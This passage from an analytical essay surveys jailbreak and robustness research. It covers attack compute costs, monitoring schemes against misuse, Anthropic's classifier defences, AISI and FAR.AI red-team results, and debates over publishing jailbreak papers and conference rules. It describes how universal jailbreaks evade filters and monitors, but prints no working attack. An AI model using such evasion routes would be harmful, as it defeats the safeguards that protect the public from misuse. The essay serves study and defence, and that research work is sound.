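In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses. For each attack and model, they plotted the success rate against the average computation per request, and read off how much computation the attack needed to succeed on half the requests. They tested one model before and after extra safety training, with up to ten attempts per request.

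| Attack | Success before | Success after | Trillions of operations to reach 50%, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Medium cost | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Most expensive, needs the weights | 36% | 67% | Never reached 50% | 189.0 |

The training helped a little against the first attack and more against the second, but made the third considerably more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the third attack produces text unlike anything a person would write.

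In another family of models, later stages of training undid some of the earlier protection, so the final version was less safe than an earlier one. The attack that needed the least computation succeeded on 50% of requests after one stage and 90% after the last, and the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests fell by about half.

The differences in computation are small in practical terms. Even the attack that used the most computation needed only three to ten hours on one graphics chip for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the judge's computation as part of the attack, which makes large and small models look more alike because that amount is the same whichever model is attacked. They relied on an automatic judge, tested only fairly small open models and didn't design attacks against particular defences. Counting operations also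 leaves out human effort, which Apruzzese and colleagues found earlier attack research had ignored. Colin Raffel, a co-author, describes the paper in *Updates, April 2026* (Raffel, 2026) as a first step towards asking whether an attack is worth the effort.

Still, "not making any progress" is too strong, because these experiments found both improvement and deterioration, which would be impossible if progress could not be measured. The paper does justify the narrower claim that a low attack success rate reported by a defence's inventors is poor evidence that the field is advancing.

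### Two reasons for doing the research

Rando and colleagues want reviewers to judge each paper by its stated purpose, whether real-world security or scientific understanding. They don't ask researchers to stop. Rando made a related argument about jailbreak papers in an earlier blog post.

They accept a vague definition in a security paper if the potential harm is clear and immediate. If someone gets a widely used assistant to send private emails to a stranger, the company needs to know, even if nobody can calculate a meaningful success rate. In a paper about scientific understanding, they want a narrow, formally defined problem, so that other researchers can compare results and build on them. A new defence that lowers an automatic judge's score on an old list of requests may not meet either standard.

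This would help reviewers reject papers that use a security story to excuse poor science, or the reverse. Security work would still need measurement, though. A company choosing between two defences has to know which works better against its likely attackers, and one alarming example can't show this.

Schwinn and six colleagues made much the same diagnosis in February 2025 in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, but they focused on fixing the experiments. They argued that misaligned objectives had held back robustness research for a decade and that researchers were about to repeat the mistake with language models. They proposed simpler datasets, goals that researchers can measure directly even if these are only proxies for real harm, open models, and public leaderboards. For closed models, they wanted companies to give researchers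 access to versions that don't change. They also presented arguments against their own position and promised to review it after a year or more.

A measurable goal might be to stop a model from revealing a random password it was told to keep secret. A program can check whether the password appears in the answer, so no judge is needed. Researchers could fix the number of attempts, limit the attacker's computation and repeat the test on the same model years later.

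Such a test would deal with most of the measurement problems but would bring back the one that Gilmer and colleagues described in 2018. Developers could become very good at protecting passwords without making it any harder to get dangerous instructions from a model. Someone would have to test whether the improvement carries over, and researchers still disagree about the equivalent question for small changes to images.

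## Whether robustness work makes deployed models harder to misuse

Companies already sell models that could help someone commit a serious crime, and they rely on safeguards to prevent it. This gives robustness research a practical purpose, even if researchers can't agree on a benchmark. Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in December 2023.

O'Gara thought models might help people carry out large cyberattacks or spread propaganda, but found biological terrorism the most convincing danger. O'Gara admitted that models at the time lacked key information about such weapons and might be no more useful than a textbook or a search engine. Models have since become much more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked people without expert knowledge to plan how to recover a virus in a laboratory. According to AISI's *Frontier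 AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

Developers rely on models to refuse dangerous requests, but models under attack often comply. One 2023 attack got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 46.9% of attempts and from Claude 2 in only 2.1%. Another attack from the same year succeeded against Claude 2 in 61.0% of attempts. Criminals can choose their attack, so the higher figure is a better guide to how safe Claude 2 is.

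O'Gara didn't expect an easy solution, since ten years of research had not produced one even for small images. But researchers could make progress if they studied realistic attackers. A defence that stopped only some attackers would still be useful, because most people can't invent a new attack.

The argument applies only to models that companies run on their own servers. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any filters around it. The cost of building a model with a given ability also falls quickly, so models without safeguards eventually have dangerous abilities too. Safeguards on the best models mostly give governments and others time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

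### Objections from people concerned with AI safety

Commenting on the role of this research in AI safety, Alex Ray recalled whole rooms of conference posters on small perturbations. Nearly all of them claimed that the work would help make AI safe, and Ray thought nearly all were wrong. Ray argued that adversarial training mainly makes a model more capable, by removing the errors its developers can see and leaving the ones they can't. Robustness to one attack also often doesn't carry over to another. Ray still thought adversarial training had some place in a large set of tools.

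This is a fair complaint about how researchers advertised their work. But Ray was mainly asking whether adversarial training could give an AI system the right goals, and a filter can keep a terrorist from getting help without doing that. O'Gara also wanted researchers to move on from small perturbations.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris (2024) objected more directly in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, arguing that companies could prevent catastrophic misuse with models no more robust than those of 2023. They assumed that amateurs would need hundreds of answers from a model to build a biological weapon. A company could leave advanced biology out of its main model's training data, and offer a separate biology model only to people who had shown a passport. Several automated monitors would check the queries to that model, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company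 would ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI.

The monitors could miss most dangerous queries and still catch an attacker who needs many of them, because the chance of detection grows with each query, just as the chance of a successful jailbreak grows with each attempt. If the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query and the attacker needs 100 of them, they have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. In this example, the experts read only 0.1% of all queries.

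The result depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. A commenter on the post pointed out that a model better than human experts might reveal something dangerous in a few answers. If five are enough, the chance of catching the attacker falls to 23%. Greenblatt found this case worrying too, and suggested that a person might screen every request to such a model.

The calculation also assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent. A universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a subject, might evade the monitors every time. Suppose one attacker in ten has such a jailbreak, and the monitors catch slightly more than 5% of the other attackers' dangerous queries, so the overall average is still 5%. The monitors would then catch only about 90% of attackers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected the company to ban most attackers before they found a reliable method, although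 attackers could practise on other models first.

O'Gara replied that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and that more robust monitors would make it cheaper. If a customer pays $20 a month and sends 300 queries, reading them all at 15 seconds each takes a person 75 minutes, which costs $18.75 at $15 an hour. Greenblatt agreed that better robustness would help considerably, but doubted that it was necessary.

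Greenblatt also doubted that preventing misuse was the best use of most safety researchers' time. O'Gara answered that it didn't have to be, because a subject that an organisation of a dozen people would rightly skip could still deserve a place in a field of 10,000. O'Gara expected the field to grow to that size within the decade, and suggested that robustness should for now take up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work. Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this.

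That left them disagreeing mainly about how good the monitors have to be. As O'Gara noted, nobody had publicly built or tested such a system.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues), which reports tests of a defence that puts two filters around a language model. One filter reads the user's request, and the other reads the model's response as it is written and can stop the response at any point.

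Both filters are language models. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for them, a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Another language model wrote training examples for each rule. Anthropic then added translated and rephrased versions of these examples, along with known kinds of attack. To change what the filters block, the company edits the list and retrains them.

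Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built, and each tried to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimates that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, with a likely range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gave. No attacker got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports.

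A complicated process can fail at any step. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind to suggest that the filters could greatly reduce the help an attacker gets with long processes. They call the model an illustration, and a real attacker might find the missing steps elsewhere.

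A bigger problem is that this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The company then trained cheaper filters to block information about chemical weapons. In a large set of automated attacks, 86% succeeded without the filters and less than 5% with them. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model.

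The system that people spent thousands of hours attacking is therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. When Anthropic used the improved method to cover all the original subjects, the filters refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

Sharma and colleagues also used a sample of the human attackers' requests to measure how much each part of the system helped. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, compared with about 14% for a model trained to refuse. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Nearly all the protection came from the filters, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris would have hoped. But Anthropic had trained those filters on attacks, which is the kind of robustness work O'Gara wanted.

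### The 2026 version

Attackers did eventually find universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four in an updated version of the two-filter system. They took an average of 27 hours each to find. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the companies' own accounts, AISI and its US counterpart also found some while testing several versions, and Anthropic changed the design as a result.

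The new design first uses a probe, a simple formula that multiplies the protected model's internal values by learned weights and adds them up. For a typical open model, this takes about 20,000 times fewer operations than running even a small separate language model. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier to decide whether to refuse, and it refuses about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe passes on.

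Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (two filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
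| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the two filters still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the newest system would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the two-filter system in their comparison had a rate of only 0.073%.

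The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is also fairly weak. Attackers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the two-filter system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, and the flaw took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but nobody in the paid programme found one in the previous design either. Experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

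Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. A jailbroken model may therefore give poor advice, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a better attack could degrade its answers less.

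### Independent tests

Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself. AISI is more independent, although it works closely with the companies. Its *Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and over 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. By the time of that report, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

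The improvement was also limited to a few subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team (testers who act as attackers) described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm.

Most of the newest figures concern hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied.

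The results for GPT-5.6 were similar. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more like them. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

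The six hours for hacking in 2026 and the seven hours for biology in 2025 are not directly comparable, because hacking safeguards have to let through a lot of legitimate security work, which makes them harder to design. Still, there is no evidence in the 2026 figures that AISI's experts now need weeks to break the best systems.

A criminal would probably have to do more work than these times suggest. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. AISI could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models and have parts of the defence switched off. A criminal would have none of this access, and might lose their account before finding a weakness.

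On the other hand, only one person has to find a jailbreak if that person then shares it. The attack that took ten minutes used a flaw that was already public. AISI's seven hours therefore measure how long it took to discover an attack, while reusing one may take almost no effort until the company blocks it.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking four leading models, using a program it built to combine known kinds of attack. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Developing an attack that was universal in every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The program found no universal attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

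GPT-5.6 did badly in AISI's tests and well in FAR.AI's. OpenAI's fixes before the launch may explain some of the difference, but the attackers also differed. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort of their own, while AISI's experts studied the particular system and adapted to it. FAR.AI's leaderboard is therefore closer to a measure of average-case robustness, and AISI's tests are closer to the worst case. Both kinds of test show that some companies have made attacks considerably harder, but neither shows that a determined expert would fail.

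OpenAI reports further progress since then. In its own tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the remaining danger could stay the same or even grow, because each failure may now matter more. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

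A company can also make a model harder to misuse by using broader filters, but these block more harmless work. When the filters on Claude Fable 5 detect hacking, they hand the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on hacking tests. Anthropic says it deliberately gave these filters a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they also block many requests from people trying to protect their own systems.

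Besides filters, the company uses access controls and reviews activity afterwards, much as Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk. No published test shows how many real attackers these account-level measures catch, so the 5% in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example is still an assumption.

### How much came from academic research

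Using data from a public attack contest, AISI found that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in their robustness. It concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

FAR.AI's results also suggest that published research is not enough to protect a model. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack that other companies were already countering with publicly described defences. The developers of Grok and Claude could read the same papers, yet the cost of breaking the two models differed by more than two hundredfold.

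The best-protected systems do use published research. The probe in Anthropic's newest system is based on a method that Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio published in 2016 for understanding the layers of a neural network. Sharma and colleagues built their automated tests with a published method for combining attacks, some of which they took from the research literature. They used public collections of chatbot conversations to decide how strict the filters should be. They also told the people attacking the system how it worked, as researchers had long recommended for testing defences.

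Adversarial training contributed too, but in a changed form. Anthropic trained its filters on attacks without limiting how much an attack could change the input. In early experiments, it tried training the main model on attacks that had succeeded, but the benefit did not reliably carry over to other settings, such as from text to code. This is one reason the company turned to filters. The published design does not use certified defences or ℓp limits, which were the subject of much of the academic work.

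No one has measured what share of the improvement came from academic work, and measuring it would be hard. Anthropic's employees did most of the work on both papers, with resources that few universities have, including real user traffic and $95,000 in payments to the 2025 attackers. They might have developed the same methods without the academic literature, but probably more slowly.

Another paper on a known kind of defence would do little for a company that hasn't adopted the existing defences. New research is more likely to help the companies with the strongest safeguards, because AISI's experts keep finding attacks that those safeguards don't stop. But when a paper describes such an attack for developers, everyone else can read it too.

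## The call to stop writing jailbreak papers, and what conferences accept

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a post in ICLR's 2025 blog track, Rando complained that many jailbreak papers add little to researchers' understanding of how language models fail, because they describe small variations on known attacks. The post is narrower than the position paper on the state of the field and gives more practical advice. Rando advises people not to work on new jailbreaks without a strong justification.

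### The ImageNet comparison

Rando sees a model's refusals as a security feature and a jailbreak as a tool for testing it. Researchers learned from the first jailbreaks that the feature was easy to get around. A few later ones were also important, because they worked in new ways or because a program could produce them. Since then, Rando writes, jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition". Jailbreak researchers now try to report a slightly higher attack success rate, much as ImageNet teams tried to label photographs with fewer errors than the previous winner.

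This somewhat understates ImageNet's value. In 2012 a deep network won the competition by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to switch to deep learning. All the teams labelled the same photographs and a program counted the errors, so a large gain was obviously real. Jailbreak papers differ in the requests, judges and numbers of attempts they use, and changing the judge alone can move an attack from first to last in the ranking.

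Small gains can also be luck. In Rando's example of a typical paper, the authors take models that they know are vulnerable to one attack and report that a variant succeeds 5% more often. Suppose the old attack works on 60% of requests and the new one on 65%, and that each figure comes from a separate sample of n requests. The standard error of the difference is

√((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / n).

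With 100 requests, the standard error is about 6.8 percentage points, which is more than the gain. A test would need about 750 requests for the gain to be twice the standard error, or somewhat fewer if it used the same requests for both attacks.

Rando also points out that researchers who test defences still use GCG, a well-known attack from 2023, rather than its slightly stronger successors. If those successors were much use for this, testers would presumably have adopted them.

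### The history of buffer overflows

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando recommends following the example of an older branch of computer security. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The extra data overwrites neighbouring memory, which may contain the address of the next instruction the program will run. An attacker who can change that address can take over the program. The 1996 article *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* taught a wide audience how to do this.

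According to Rando, security researchers did not write hundreds of papers about yet another overflow. The influential papers introduced new defences or fundamentally new attacks. One defence places a secret value beside the address and stops the program if that value has changed. Another puts the program's code at random places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. An attack called return-into-libc reuses code already in memory, so it works even on computers that refuse to run code supplied by an attacker.

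People kept finding ordinary overflows in products. They reported them to the manufacturers, and public databases listed them, but few of these reports became academic papers. Someone who finds that a familiar jailbreak works on a new chatbot could likewise report it to the company.

The analogy is weaker for repairs. A programmer can fix an overflow by checking the length of the data, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak usually leaves the underlying weakness in place, so a slightly different jailbreak may still work. Rando sees this as a reason not to publish the second jailbreak, since researchers already know that such patches don't remove the weakness, though an author might see it as a reason to publish.

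### What Rando would accept

Rando would still welcome a jailbreak paper at a major conference if it did one of these things:

- It breaks a model or defence whose developers claim it is robust. An attack that reliably defeated a published defence called Circuit Breakers would be an example. The requests should also be ones that the developer's own policy forbids.
- It finds a new kind of weakness, not another version of a known one.
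- It studies a new setting, such as models that take in images as well as text, or agents that act on a user's behalf.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks on twelve published defences would easily pass, as would many of the attacks AISI's experts found against well-protected systems. A variation on an existing attack that works a little better on an open model with weak safeguards would not, because the result may not apply to models that are harder to break.

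The July 2026 paper *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* offers another way to judge an attack, by how much it helps a developer make a model safer. The paper found that an attack's success rate was only weakly related to its usefulness for defence, which supports Rando's view that a higher success rate is a poor goal.

The same paper gives some support to people who publish less impressive attacks. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Suppose attacks A and B are near-copies. Either one improves a model's safety by 20 points, but using both brings no further gain. Attack C always adds 8 points. The Shapley values are 10 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C, yet the developer should use A and C, which together give 28 points, rather than A and B, which give 20. A modest attack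 that exposes a different weakness can therefore be worth more than a near-copy of a strong one, and near-copies are what Rando wants people to stop writing.

### Objections

Rando circulated the post for some time before ICLR published it, and included colleagues' objections in the published version. The most serious objection is that incremental work still helps the field. It draws in newcomers who learn how models fail, and a larger community with more shared knowledge may eventually make a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but wants these people to work on more promising problems whenever possible, because an extra researcher may make more difference there.

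Newcomers may not be ready for those problems, though. A student can vary a known attack fairly quickly, while a project on a deeper question takes longer and is more likely to fail. But students can learn by repeating and adapting known attacks without submitting the results to a major conference and using up reviewers' time. Rando's conditions apply only to papers at major conferences, which leaves room for coursework and workshops. The case for publishing small variations is also weaker now that AI agents can produce them.

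Some colleagues objected that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so nearly everyone who reads the post can decide that their own paper is the exception. Rando accepts this and suggests that researchers consult outsiders when choosing a project and that reviewers share the responsibility.

Others pointed out that deployed systems have become harder to break. Rando replies, much as the position paper does, that worst-case robustness remains unsolved.

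### Relevance rules at security conferences

If reviewers are to share the responsibility, it matters a great deal what conferences tell them to look for. USENIX's instructions for machine-learning submissions to its 2027 security symposium say that papers must be relevant to systems security researchers in general, because the symposium is about the security of computer systems. The chairs reject out-of-scope papers without sending them to reviewers.

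Every paper must also have a threat model that explains who the attacker is, which parts of the system are open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. A paper on robustness must involve an adversary who deliberately interferes with the system, so work that only makes a model cope better with random noise does not qualify.

This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018. Under these rules, the inventors of the hospital attack would have to explain how a nurse might obtain the detector's weights and a third of the access log. But USENIX only requires papers to explain how practical an attack is and sets no minimum, so reviewers still have to decide whether the explanation is good enough.

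USENIX also tells authors to file some papers under the problem they concern. For example, a new attack on a phishing detector belongs under web security, not machine learning security. A reviewer who knows about phishing should then be more likely to read the paper, and more likely than other reviewers to notice if a real phisher would do something simpler.

These rules still allow attack papers. The same page lists adversarial examples, prompt injection and jailbreaks among the subjects USENIX welcomes. The rules aren't new for 2027, since USENIX used almost identical wording for its 2026 symposium.

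USENIX's scope rules also differ from Rando's. A paper that improves a known jailbreak by five points against a popular chatbot can be in scope, because it needs only a plausible attacker and a practical attack. USENIX also judges every submission on originality, so a reviewer who agrees with Rando could still reject the paper as unoriginal, though other reviewers could accept it.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has a similar rule about scope for 2027. Its chairs may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy, and theoretical papers must include a convincing case that their results matter in practice. The topics for the 2026 symposium included "Novel attacks on ML systems", which is closer to Rando's position because it specifies novelty. The symposium publishes a short statement with each accepted paper, giving the reviewers' reasons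 for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Reviewers can therefore accept a useful attack and still warn readers that its threat model is doubtful.

HotSoS, a smaller meeting on the science of security sponsored by the US National Security Agency, put jailbreaks and defences against them first on its list of topics for 2026. At the end of the list, the organisers invited any other cybersecurity work except cryptography and "offensive security". They listed jailbreaks under the heading of defending AI systems, so they evidently regard this kind of attack research as defensive. However, HotSoS is weak evidence about publication, because it accepts posters, unfinished work and papers that have already appeared elsewhere.

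### Machine-learning conferences

A researcher whose paper is out of scope at a security conference can send it to a machine-learning one. ICML listed robustness and safety among its topics for 2026 and did not require a threat model. The security conferences' rules may therefore move some papers to other conferences without reducing the total number of papers.

NeurIPS (2026) lets authors label a paper as a negative result, meaning that its main contribution is to explain why something doesn't work. This could suit a study of why a defence failed, although NeurIPS says it expects the bar for such papers to be high. In 2026, USENIX invited papers that repeat earlier studies, but it dropped that category for 2027. A researcher rechecking a published defence now has to submit the work to USENIX as ordinary research.

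### Rules about harm

The conferences also expect researchers to warn the people responsible for a vulnerable system. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX tells authors to do this as soon as they discover a flaw. It may reject a paper if they submit it before giving the warning and have no convincing reason for the delay. The IEEE symposium normally lets authors wait until the deadline for replying to reviewers.

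NeurIPS instead asks authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This could give a company more influence over when a paper appears, since the company writes the procedures. All these rules work best when someone can fix the flaw, but jailbreaks often can't be fixed. Fixing them is hardest when anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer can't change copies that other people already have.

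Some of the conferences' wording might discourage authors. Under the 2026 USENIX guidelines, the right decision can be not to do a study, or to keep its results private. NeurIPS prohibits circulating research that "facilitates illegal activity", which, read strictly, could cover a jailbreak that gets a model to help with a crime. But that phrase appears in a passage on human rights, and NeurIPS clearly expects papers that expose vulnerabilities, since it tells their authors how to disclose them.

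Conferences appear to rarely reject papers on ethical grounds. ICML's ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, and its program chairs do so for ethical reasons only in extreme cases. In *Research Ethics*, ICML asks authors to discuss risks directly connected with their methods, but not every speculative misuse. The IEEE symposium's research ethics committee can recommend rejection, and the symposium asks anyone who develops a new attack to discuss how people could use it for harm.

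USENIX has even relaxed its requirements. It required an ethics appendix in 2026, but for 2027 it only strongly encourages one and expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis. In both years it lets authors keep their code private if attackers might misuse it. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold back an accepted paper until the first day of the symposium.

These rules show what conferences ask for, not what reviewers accept. To tell whether reviewers have become stricter about jailbreak papers, we would need to know how many each conference received and rejected over several years, and the calls for papers don't include those figures.

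### Counting the papers

The number of papers that researchers post online is easier to follow. Most researchers use arXiv, a free server for papers that may not be peer-reviewed yet. Carlini's list of arXiv papers about adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation that a program updates every week. By 1 September 2026, the university had found another 2,806 papers, or about 240 a month.

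The program learned from Carlini's list which words are typical of such papers. It first gives each word in a text a value, usually

(number of times the word appears) × log(N/n),

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. "Adversarial" gets a high value if a text uses it often and most other texts don't use it at all, while "the" gets almost none. The program multiplies each value by a weight it has learned, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability:

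1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

It lists every paper with a probability of at least 40%.

The program scored an AUC of 0.998 on papers that the Waseda group had kept out of its training. This means that, given one random paper from Carlini's list and one random paper not on it, the program would assign the higher probability to the paper from the list 99.8% of the time. But because relevant papers are rare, errors can still make up a large share of the papers that even a program this good lists. If it screened 30,000 papers a month and wrongly listed 0.2% of the irrelevant ones, about 60 of the 240 papers it listed each month would be errors.

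Some entries on the August list look doubtful, such as a paper about sharing defensive resources in a mathematical game, which scored 40%, and one about improving image generators, which scored 41%. But a new benchmark for prompt injection also scored only 41%, and a study of how to detect successful jailbreaks scored 43%. Since papers so clearly on the subject barely made the list, other relevant papers have probably fallen just below the cutoff. The program may be worst at recognising the newest topics, because their vocabulary is less common in Carlini's older entries.

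The total also depends heavily on the 40% limit, since only about a third of August's 226 papers scored 80% or more. For these reasons, adding 2,806 to 13,697 does not give a reliable size for the field, and a small difference between the two lists is not good evidence that researchers changed their behaviour.

Carlini said in his 2024 talk that there were over nine thousand papers, which allows a rough comparison. If the number was between 9,000 and 10,000 in mid-2024, his list then grew by about 250 to 320 papers a month until it stopped, or more slowly if the figure in the talk was already out of date. The Waseda rate of 240 is slightly below this range, possibly because output fell slightly or because the papers were chosen differently.

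The Waseda list shows no clear decline either. It has 220 papers for July 2026 and 226 for August, about 10% fewer than the monthly average up to June. Two summer months are too few to establish a trend, and the 1 September update may have missed some papers from the end of August.

However, the field has probably shrunk as a share of all research. Physics Today has given arXiv's average as roughly 24,000 submissions a month, of which 240 papers would be 1%. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, of which 240 would be 0.6%. The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026), citing arXiv's figures, reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled.

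Rando's advice might have contributed to this relative decline, but so might the program's difficulty with new topics or the growing popularity of other parts of AI. The evidence suggests only that leading security conferences demand a convincing explanation of why an attack matters, and that researchers are still posting attacks and defences at about the same rate as before.

### The limit on submissions

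A newer rule, announced by Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, limits each person to two new arXiv submissions a month from 1 October 2026, whatever the subject. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024, and the September 2026 papers had led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris said that AI tools were contributing to the increase and called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

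arXiv's concerns partly resemble Rando's. 闻乐 writes that arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami papers", which each report one slice of a single piece of research. An attack paper that adds a few points to an earlier result could fit either description. But the monthly limit takes no account of quality, and rejected papers count towards it just as accepted ones do.

Avasthi (2026) criticised arXiv for letting its volunteers' available time determine how much research enters the record, and argued that people using AI tools can now legitimately get from one result to the next in days. This could apply to attack research, where an agent may test many ideas overnight, although a researcher could combine the results in one paper.

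The limit is unlikely to reduce the number of attack papers much. At two papers each, 120 people could submit all 240 of the field's monthly papers. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. Five colleagues who write everything together could still post ten papers a month. USENIX and the IEEE symposium count more strictly, including every paper that bears an author's name. USENIX allows seven per submission round and the IEEE symposium allows six.

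The Waseda count ended a month before the limit took effect, so it can't show whether attack papers have become less common since. Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions across all subjects rose again in October, to a record 42,152.

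## Google DeepMind's approval of security papers

Conferences and arXiv publish their rules, and authors whose papers they reject can submit elsewhere. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, also need their employer's approval before they release a paper. On 5 March 2025, Carlini announced that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years, largely because of how it handled that approval.

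Carlini joined Google Brain, another Google laboratory, after finishing a PhD in 2018, and thought it was by far the best place for open research. Google merged Brain into DeepMind in 2023. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" over several years. He blamed DeepMind's leadership but praised his colleagues and immediate managers. He wrote that he had kept publishing only by forcing his papers through, regardless of the rules, though outsiders might have thought he was having no trouble.

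Carlini held two beliefs that he thought the leadership didn't share. The first was that research on security and on flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. The second was that scientific papers should be written for scientists, without the "puff" of a press release or the hedging of a legal brief. A company could go against the second belief without blocking a paper, for instance by approving a paper on a serious flaw in its chatbot only if the authors call the flaw a possible limitation.

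The public post is a much shortened version of a document Carlini sent to colleagues, which included details and suggested improvements. He saw no compelling public interest in publishing his specific complaints, so the post names no paper, gives no number of refusals or delays, and leaves out the reasons managers gave. Carlini doesn't say that DeepMind stopped any of his papers outright. Readers can't tell whether the trouble was mostly about attacks on Google's products, attacks on other companies' products or the wording. The post is good evidence that a leading researcher found the process bad enough to leave an "otherwise-fantastic job", but weak evidence about which papers DeepMind would refuse.

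### The Financial Times report

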